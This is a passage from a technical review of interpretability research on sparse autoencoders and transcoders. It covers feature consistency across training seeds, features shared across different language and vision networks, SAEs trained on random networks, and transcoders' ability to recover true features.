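The order of the features means nothing, so researchers first have to decide which feature of one run to compare with which feature of the other. They usually use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose two features from each run have these similarities:

| | Run 2, feature X | Run 2, feature Y |
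|---|---|---|
| Run 1, feature A | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Run 1, feature B | 0.90 | 0.16 |

X is the closest counterpart of both A and B, but only one of them can be matched with it. Pairing A with X and B with Y gives a total of 1.11. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.70, so the algorithm chooses the second pairing. Some researchers skip this step and compare each feature with its nearest counterpart, even if several features share the same one. For SAEs, the results are usually similar.

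Most studies count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees or less. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, since two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.035. But this threshold leaves room for real differences, since at a similarity of 0.7 only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

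### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They matched the SAEs once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same counterpart in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

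The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as the number of runs increased. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in an average run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unique to one run no matter how many runs were added.

Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to its assigned counterpart in the other run was only about 0.1. A single dictionary can therefore miss interpretable features that another run would have found.

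Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased the overlap, while a larger dictionary or more active features per input reduced it. Peng and colleagues, who compared only decoder directions, also found less overlap with larger dictionaries in an embedding model. The match between two runs was 92% for a dictionary of 512 features, 87% for 4,096 and 55% for 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% agreement for a dictionary of 15 features. Dictionary size helps to explain the 94% that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2 small, since earlier studies with such high figures used smaller dictionaries, as well as ReLU instead of TopK.

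The effect of architecture is disputed. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found TopK SAEs more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.80 on language-model activations. This figure averages over all pairs, so it is not comparable with the 30% of features that passed a threshold. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) say that part of the disagreement may come from different numbers of dead (never active) features.

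### Agreement from a shared starting point

Runs can also agree because they started with the same dictionary. The archetypal SAE, a design from 2025, requires every dictionary direction to be close to a weighted average of representative activations, which are the centres of clusters in the data. Its developers reported much better agreement between runs, but Brzozowski and Chung point out that every run used the cluster centres as its initial dictionary, so the dictionaries were identical before training began.

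Brzozowski and Chung tracked the average distance (one minus cosine similarity) between two dictionaries during training on Pythia-160M. With different random starts, the distance between archetypal SAEs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while the distance between ordinary TopK SAEs fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint had slowed convergence. In another test, ordinary TopK SAEs that started from the same cluster centres agreed more closely than archetypal ones. The experiments used the original settings and covered one layer of one language model and a single class of images, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

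They also found a problem with the cosine measure. If the average activation is far from zero, all the cluster centres lie in roughly the same direction from the origin, which raises their cosine similarity. In Pythia, subtracting the mean activation reduced their average similarity from 0.36 to 0.002.

Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed also contributed to the good matches another group found between SAEs on neighbouring layers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had told them that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.

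### What changes from run to run

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

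The table compares some of the designs they tested.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |

This supports the finding that ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty are more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, but they reconstruct the activations less accurately.

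Unstable features were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones. They tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions but only 11% of those for stable features. To measure how much the features mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable or unstable ones from the reconstruction and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the next-word predictions much less, even though the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for the difference in frequency. Most of the predictive information is therefore in the features that recur across runs.

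As a group, the unstable features in one run had main directions that described the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as its own. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that unstable features from different runs often lie in the same subspace but point in different directions within it. That subspace is large, however. Unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, against 80% for stable features, so knowing the subspace does little to identify any particular feature.

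Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had random directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the 20 features violate the spark condition and Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem does not apply. Different runs could recover the same plane but different directions within it, much as a dictionary for activations on a circle can rotate freely. They do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

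### Crowded features are more stable

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, November 2026) reported that in TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, crowded features were more likely to reappear in other runs than isolated ones. Crowding was measured as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. This result is the opposite of what one might expect if freedom within a subspace causes instability, since another run could easily divide a crowded region differently.

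Crowding predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816. This is the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Predicting stability from how often a feature was active gave an AUROC of only 0.610. Combining six statistics from a single run raised the AUROC to 0.869, so a researcher can make a reasonable guess about stability without training a second SAE. The same predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

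The matches between runs are much closer than general crowding would produce. Crowded features could match more easily because another run is bound to have some direction nearby, so Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features were active. The activations of a stable feature and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was close to zero. When they randomly rotated one of the dictionaries, no feature had a match at the 0.7 threshold.

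A region may be crowded because it contains important concepts, to which every run devotes many features. Crowding alone cannot make features stable, because the 20 features in the artificial plane were crowded but unstable. Like most of these studies, the experiment used the same data in the same order for every run. Lim and colleagues think this makes the dictionaries easier to match, so fully independent runs might agree less.

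### Two ways to make runs agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* treats instability as something that better training could fix. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, up to the order and signs of the features. The definition covers codes as well because, even if every run learns the same dictionary, an activation may have several possible codes. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes use two features, so sparsity doesn't favour either.

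They blame three characteristics of ordinary SAEs and propose a change for each:

- Codes cannot be negative, so a dictionary often needs separate features for opposite directions. The new version keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and allows negative ones.
- Features that are active together may have directions that are too similar, as in the example above. An extra penalty pushes such groups of directions towards right angles.
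- One matrix multiplication may be too simple to find the right code. A new encoder refines its answer over five steps.

Nelson and colleagues call the version with the first two changes iSAE and the version with all three iSAE-ME. They prove that two runs will nearly agree if they reconstruct the activations accurately, their directions meet a condition like the one the penalty encourages, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. When they later formalised the proof in Lean, they found one of their original assumptions was too weak and replaced it.

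The table shows the average similarity of matched directions and the overlap between codes. Overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: codes | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative codes | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
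| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the full set of changes made the runs almost identical. On Pythia, negative codes alone gave the best agreement, and the multistep encoder removed that gain on both measures, although it reconstructed the activations best. On a vision network, iSAE had the highest code overlap, 0.59 compared with 0.52 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mainly that optimisation on real activations fails to reach the solutions their theorem describes.

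ConSDL, the method in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), has no trained encoder. Instead, it runs an optimisation algorithm on each activation to find a sparse code using the current dictionary. It then recalculates the strengths of the chosen features without the activity penalty, which would make them too small, and updates the dictionary. It also penalises similar directions among features that are active together.

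Over 36 combinations of network, dictionary size and sparsity, the average similarity between runs was 0.84 for directions, and the average correlation was 0.78 for feature strengths. These scores were 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six SAE designs, but 1.9% and 13.3% above the best competing design on each measure. Training also takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues tested only fairly small networks.

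### Does more consistent mean closer to the truth?

In artificial data, methods that give consistent results across runs also tend to recover the true features. Choi and colleagues tested several methods on 16 datasets and found that agreement between runs correlated with recovery at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. Song and colleagues also found that agreement tracked recovery when the SAE had the true dictionary size. But both teams generated their data as sparse sums of fixed directions, so a method that assumes this structure had a unique right answer to converge on, and real activations may not have one.

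There is also some evidence from a real network, GPT-2. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a copy with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so comparing features across seeds revealed a difference that the description scores could miss. This suggests that stable features reflect something the network learned, though that could be a property of the activations rather than a variable that later layers use.

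Consistency across seeds can also improve for reasons that have little to do with whether the features are correct. When Choi and colleagues removed the penalty on similar directions, agreement on the image network CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, partly because 5,564 of the 12,288 features were now near-duplicates of others.

Dictionaries can also become more consistent across seeds by losing live features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. By Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the proportion of live features shared between runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in one setting the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose only from at most 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with around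 1,500 features would learn much the same ones. Steering with the surviving features worked about twice as often, so the smaller dictionary may still be more useful.

Choosing the sparsity level that gives the most consistent features could make the features worse. In GPT-2, lowering k from 64 to 32 increased the share of stable features. But if 32 is too low for this layer, the SAE may mix true features together, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. The dictionary at k = 32 would then be more consistent but also more mixed than the one at 64.

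### Comparing ablations across seeds

All these comparisons look at the dictionary or its codes. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, instead compares how matched features affect the network's output. Li used three settings that varied the vision network (DINOv2 or SigLIP), the layer and the dictionary size. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each, and matched every sampled feature to one in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs.

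The test has three steps:

1. Subtract one feature's contribution from the activations at the chosen layer, run the remaining layers, and record the change in the output, δ.
2. Do the same with its match from the other SAE, and call that change δ′.
3. Calculate the error, Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖², where the sums run over a set of images.

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning the two effects differ by at most half the size of the first effect. The error is exactly 0.25 if the second ablation changes the output in the same direction but half as much, and 1 if it has no effect. Li chose the bound before measuring the three settings. The table also gives results for strong matches, whose encoder and decoder similarities are both above 0.7.

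| Setting | All pairs that passed | Strong matches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

In one control, Li matched the features to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Another control kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, and none of 4,608 pairs passed. So the successful pairs did not pass because all ablations have similar effects. A different bound would change the pass rates, but not the order of the settings. At DINOv2 layer 6, 7.5% of pairs passed with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with 0.5. This layer also had by far the most active features, about 552 per token, so its low pass rate may be partly due to its SAEs' lack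 of sparsity.

Every pair that passed was a strong match, but many strong matches failed. Direction matching misses these failures because a direction specifies what a feature adds, but not when or how much. Li showed this with copies of SAEs that kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoder rows among the features. Each feature and its match had a decoder similarity of exactly 1, yet all 640 pairs failed. Comparing what two features add at the chosen layer also accounts for when and how much each feature adds, and it correctly predicted whether a pair would pass for about 99% of pairs. This comparison can still be wrong. On images that Li had not used to select it, one pair had an error of only 0.178 at that layer but 0.451 at the output.

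Passing the test shows that two features are nearly interchangeable for an ablation on those images, but not that either is an internal variable, because two runs that had both learned "blue square" would also pass.

Li also tried replacing a feature with a fitted weighted sum of the contributions of all the features in the other run's SAE. If runs merely choose different directions within the same subspace, such a combination might have the same effect as the original feature. In the best setting, the number of passes rose only from 1,790 to 1,852. Among pairs that were not strong matches, at most 11 passed in any setting. A combination can point in the right direction and still fail if its features are inactive on the inputs where the original was active. Li studied ReLU SAEs in vision networks, while Gerasimov and colleagues worked mainly with TopK SAEs in a language model, so the results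 do not contradict each other. But even when two runs share a subspace, a researcher may not be able to rebuild one run's features from the other's.

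## Do different networks share features, and what would that show?

When SAEs are trained on the same network from different seeds, comparing them mainly tests the SAE method. Comparing SAEs trained on different networks can show whether the networks learned similar features. If they did, those features are not peculiar to one network's training.

Cosine similarity doesn't work for comparing features across networks. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Even networks of equal width may hold the same information in rotated coordinates. Researchers instead compare when features are active or how the directions are arranged within each dictionary, or they train one dictionary on several networks.

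### Matching features by their activity

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) combined the first two approaches. The researchers ran two language models on the same text and paired each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in the other's whose activity correlated most highly with it. Both models had to divide text into the same tokens. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features shared a partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained.

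Next, they compared the geometry of the paired features. If one dictionary places "Monday" near "Tuesday" and far from "anger", the other may arrange the corresponding features in the same way, even though its coordinates are different. They used two measures:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every two features in each dictionary, then checks whether the two sets of distances have a similar ranking.
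- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) drops the directions with little variance, then finds the linear combinations of each dictionary's coordinates that agree best across the pairs. The score is their average correlation. This measure allows for stretching as well as rotation.

For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004 for random pairs. The feature pairs that remained after filtering were therefore arranged much more similarly in the two models than chance would produce, but the distances between features matched only loosely, and the comparison left out most features.

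A low similarity score between two networks is hard to interpret because it may come from poor SAEs. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on the same small network, Pythia-70m, and the average SVCCA score for matching layers was only 0.376. They attribute this partly to short training.

### One dictionary for several networks

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid matching by training a single SAE on several networks. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same numbered list of features. Each training step picks one network at random, encodes its activations into a sparse code c, and uses c to reconstruct the activations of every network. With three networks, the loss is

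‖h₁ − D₁c‖ + ‖h₂ − D₂c‖ + ‖h₃ − D₃c‖.

The researchers trained 6,144 features on the final layers of three vision networks: DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three, though not always on the same parts of the same images. When a feature was active in DINOv2, it was also active in both other networks 27% of the time. The corresponding figures for SigLIP and ViT were 34% and 33%. The rates were higher for the 100 or so most important features, at 50–80%.

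Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the universal SAE with an ordinary SAE trained separately on each network. Only 23% of the universal SAE's features for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT had a match in the ordinary SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5, a looser threshold than the usual 0.7. They conclude that joint training uncovers shared concepts that separate training misses. The low overlap also means that two reasonable training methods gave mostly different dictionaries for the same activations.

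*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The dictionary explained 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. Training required the same features to be active in all four models at each point in the text, which forces some agreement. *SharedSAE* therefore also selected each model's 128 active features separately. On average, 59 of the 128 were the same in all four models, and the median correlation between feature strengths was about 0.79. Training had still encouraged the encoders to agree, so this test is not fully independent.

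The features' effects were less consistent across models. Measures of how well a description fitted a feature's activity had correlations of about 0.9 between models, but the correlation was 0.48 for a measure of the feature's effect on the output. Ognev and colleagues conclude that models can have a feature with the same meaning but use it differently.

In both designs, each network keeps its own directions, and the networks share only the code, meaning which features are active on an input and how strongly. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) instead learn one set of directions shared by all the networks and a private set for each. They first use fixed random matrices to give all activations the same number of dimensions. For ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared directions explained 54% of the variance, and adding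 the private ones raised this to 60%. However, the training loss includes an extra penalty for errors made by the shared part alone, which favours a large shared part.

Crosscoders have a similar bias. A crosscoder combines the activations of two networks into one code and reconstructs both from it. Each feature has a direction d_A in network A and d_B in network B, and researchers judge how exclusive it is from

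‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

A value near 1 means the feature belongs to A, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both networks. A shared feature can reduce two reconstruction errors at once, so training favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) counter this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by reserving some features for each network. On artificial data, their version found more of the concepts exclusive to one network but also produced more false positives.

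They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. With the modified crosscoder, they found a Llama-exclusive "American exceptionalism" feature and several Qwen-exclusive features for pro-China narratives. With the standard crosscoder, they found only one broad feature of this kind, for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and it was less exclusive to Qwen. How much two networks seem to share therefore depends partly on the crosscoder's design.

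Jiralerspong and Bricken also have some evidence that shared features affect behaviour. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and used the shared features to translate it into Qwen's activation space. Adding the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way.

### Do shared features belong to the data?

Networks may agree simply because they process the same inputs. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a statistical model in which an activation is

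h = A(z ⊙ m) + noise.

Here z is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the input has, m gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the feature directions. A and m depend on the network, but z depends only on the input, so on this view different networks share z.

Bangachev and colleagues compared 30 sets of representations from language, image and multimodal models. For each item in a collection of captioned photographs, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in two models. The overlap was usually greater for SAE codes than for the original activations, especially between text and image models. In another experiment, representations from language models and text-embedding models were more similar for common English words than for rare ones. The researchers attribute this difference to noise,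 because the models are trained on fewer examples of rare words.

If their account is right, shared features are evidence about attributes of the data, and so about something close to the data-generating factors. But being shared does not make these features internal variables of either network. Networks A and B in the coloured-shapes example have identical activations at one layer, so every method in this section could show perfect agreement there, even though the networks' next layers use different variables.

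Agreement between networks may still help researchers find candidates for internal variables. A network has limited capacity, so if several networks use some of it to represent the same attribute, that attribute is probably useful for their tasks. This argument is weaker for structure that would be present in the activations even without training.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how interpretable SAE features are when the network has learned little or nothing. They trained TopK SAEs on several versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

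| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random |
| Randomised except embeddings | Random, as above | Learned |
| Untrained | From before the first training step | From before the first training step |
| Control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token appears |

For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on examples where the feature was active. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. The trained and random versions often had similar scores, especially for the larger models, while the control was close to chance. Most measures of reconstruction were also similar. In a similar but smaller experiment on Pythia-70m, Lan and colleagues found that SAEs explained 75% of the variance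 on average for the trained network and 71% for a random one.

In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, even in late layers. One feature, for example, responded to "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Andersen". In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broader features still had accurate descriptions.

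Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure that is already in the input. Suppose the input is a sparse sum, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

Only the directions have changed, so two random networks with different matrices would contain the same code z. A method that matches features by their activity could then pair the two networks' features even though neither network had learned anything. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in the researchers' toy experiments, small random networks with ReLU produced outputs at least as easy to describe sparsely as their inputs. The researchers leave open whether this explains the results for language models.

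Some evidence suggests that agreement between trained networks goes beyond this. Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for trained Pythia-70m with SAEs for a version with random weights. Only about 1% of feature pairs passed their filters, and those pairs had very low similarity. But these SAEs had little training, and with similar SAEs only 2–4% of pairs passed even when both networks were trained. The comparison also can't show whether SAEs recover data-generating factors or the network's internal variables, because training may teach two networks the same facts about their data.

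A good description score does not show that the network learned the feature, let alone that later layers use it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely including random networks as a baseline and measuring how abstract the features are. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained networks.

### Recovering factors up to a linear map

If training made a network represent the data-generating factors themselves, evidence about the data would also be evidence about the network's activations. The theorem that Klindt and colleagues rely on gives conditions under which this happens:

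1. The factors z form a point on a sphere in d dimensions, and a process based on clusters generates the data from them.
2. A continuous encoder turns each input into an activation h, which also has d dimensions.
3. A linear classifier predicts the label from h.
4. Training finds the encoder and classifier with the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

Then h = Lz for some matrix L. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the labels are side information.

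If two networks meet these conditions for the same factors, with h₁ = L₁z and h₂ = L₂z, and L₁ is invertible, then

h₂ = L₂L₁⁻¹h₁.

A single matrix would translate one network's activations into the other's. The language models that Ognev and colleagues studied don't fit this exactly. Their shared dictionary translated activations more accurately than the best linear map plus a constant for all 12 source-target pairs of models, though its score relied on some information about the size of the target's code. This doesn't directly test the theorem, because they took activations from about 85% of the way through each model, before the final layer.

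Two networks' representations can be related by an exact linear map and still use different coordinates. For example, one network could represent size and brightness separately, and another could represent their sum and difference. Klindt and colleagues propose using sparse coding to separate the mixed factors. However, sparse coding requires most factors to be inactive on any given input, while the theorems that establish such linear maps often assume dense factors, meaning that most are active at once. Klindt and colleagues also describe extending the theory to superposition as an open problem.

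Researchers would then use interpretability scores to check the result, assuming that a true factor is easier to interpret than a mixture. But the experiments on random networks suggest that a feature could score highly by recovering a simple property of the text, such as the presence of the token "Christian", even if it is not evidence of anything the network learned.

The theorem also applies only to the layer that feeds the linear classifier, not to the variables a network computes before that layer, such as the sines and cosines in the modular-addition network.

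## Does predicting a layer's output from its input identify the features?

Unlike an SAE, which learns from a layer's activations alone, a transcoder also learns from what the network computes next. It is a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, usually for an MLP, the block of neurons in each transformer layer.

### From activations to computations

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define a transcoder for an MLP with input x and output y as

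z = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Dz + b′

and train it to minimise the average of

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

An SAE uses the same formulas, except that x and y are the same vector. In a transcoder, each feature has an input direction (a row of E), which determines when it is active, and an output direction (a column of D), which it adds to the layer's output.

This makes it easier to trace how features affect one another. The effect of an SAE feature before an MLP on one after it passes through thousands of neurons, whose responses depend on the input, so a connection measured on one sentence may not exist in another. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer is

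zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where dᵢ is the output direction of the first and eⱼ the input direction of the second. Only zᵢ depends on the text. If a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, a researcher can therefore check the weights to see whether English surnames would too. (Contributions that pass through attention heads need an extra term.) The features were about as easy to understand as those of an SAE. In a blind comparison on a small language model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features.

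In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that researchers underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder describes how a layer turns one activation into another. The transcoder's description can be wrong even if all its predictions are right, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list by different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness means using the same steps as the original network.

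Each ReLU neuron puts a bend in the layer's function, as in Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, and a dictionary that reproduced the function on every possible input would need the same bends. This gives some reason to expect a transcoder to be faithful, but a transcoder only approximates the function, and only on the inputs in its training data.

### A language model with known units

To test whether transcoders recover the right features, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model whose units they knew. It has five layers and learned from short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token:

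y = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x)).

The output is always a sum of eight known directions. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given only a description of a neuron, another language model identified where the neuron was active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every true output direction, they found the most similar direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions would average about 0.23, because at least one of 8,192 candidates in 256 dimensions is usually somewhat close.

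The low SAE score is surprising because the SAE's assumptions hold exactly here. The true directions would be a perfect solution, with the right dictionary size and sparsity, but the SAE found other directions that explained 96% of the variance. The transcoder explained 99%, although it had the harder task of predicting y without seeing it. Korznikov and colleagues think having to reproduce the layer's behaviour ruled out convenient but false features.

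The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with other designs. BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between tokens, and Matryoshka is the nested design described earlier. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Setting | Transcoder: similarity | Transcoder: variance unexplained | SAE: similarity | SAE: variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 active features | 0.66 | 2.4% | 0.38 | 6.8% |
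| 16 active features | 0.72 | 0.7% | 0.47 | 2.5% |
| BatchTopK | 0.70 | 1.0% | 0.41 | 4.5% |
| Matryoshka | 0.56 | 3.6% | 0.37 | 5.3% |

Better reconstruction doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The Matryoshka transcoder had about the same error as the original SAE (3.8%), but its directions were closer to the true ones.

Even so, a similarity of 0.709 is far from recovery, and only just passes the loose threshold of 0.7 that researchers use to match features across seeds. The input directions were worse, at 0.564. The transcoder had the same form and size as the layer, so it could have reached zero error by copying the layer's neurons, but it reached 1% error with quite different features. Training may have got stuck, or there may be many solutions that are almost as good as the true one. In either case, someone who saw only the 1% error could not tell that the features were so far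 off. The similarity is also an average, so the transcoder may have recovered some features well and missed others.

A similar gap appears in a larger network. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained a new MLP to imitate one from the language model Gemma 3 4B. The copy had the same architecture and number of neurons, and left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained. But only 73% of the original neurons had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both input and output directions. When the copy had half as many neurons, the figure fell to 28%. The copy was trained without a sparsity penalty, so the penalty cannot be the only obstacle to recovery.

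### A feature that the network lacks

Olah's toy model shows how a sparsity penalty can produce a false feature. The network computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two ReLU neurons per entry:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Most entries of a typical input are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly the right features.

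Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly. The network treats it like any other input and uses three neurons, one for each nonzero entry. But the transcoder can save two active features by learning one for p as a whole, such as

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2),

with p as its output direction. On p, this equals 3 − 2 = 1, so the feature produces the whole output by itself.

The ordinary features must then stay off when the input is p. For example, the feature for x₁ could become ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), with similar changes for x₂ and x₃. This is 0 on p and still 1 on (1, 0, 0). But on (1, 1, 0), the features for x₁ and x₂ are each 0.5 and the feature for p is off, so the transcoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If such inputs are rare in the training data, the error adds little to the training loss. Olah found a feature for p even when p made up 5% of the data,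 and found that such features depend on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

A network may have memorised a common phrase, in which case a transcoder should have a feature for it. But in the toy model, the memorised point is a property of the transcoder's training data, and the network has no corresponding variable.

The coloured-shapes example has the same problem. For a blue square, network A's next layer adds the output directions of its blue and square neurons. A transcoder could instead have one "blue square" feature whose output direction is the sum of those two directions. With one such feature for each of the four familiar objects, it would reproduce the layer exactly on those objects, with one active feature instead of two. Training a transcoder to predict the layer's output therefore doesn't remove the bias towards combined features.

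### Matching the Jacobian

Olah suggests comparing the transcoder with the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. For the first three entries at p, the two Jacobians are:

| | Effect of x₁ on outputs 1, 2, 3 | Effect of x₂ | Effect of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Transcoder with a feature for p | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

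The outputs agree at p, but the reasons for them do not. In the transcoder, increasing x₁ also increases the second and third outputs. Jacobian matching adds the penalty

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

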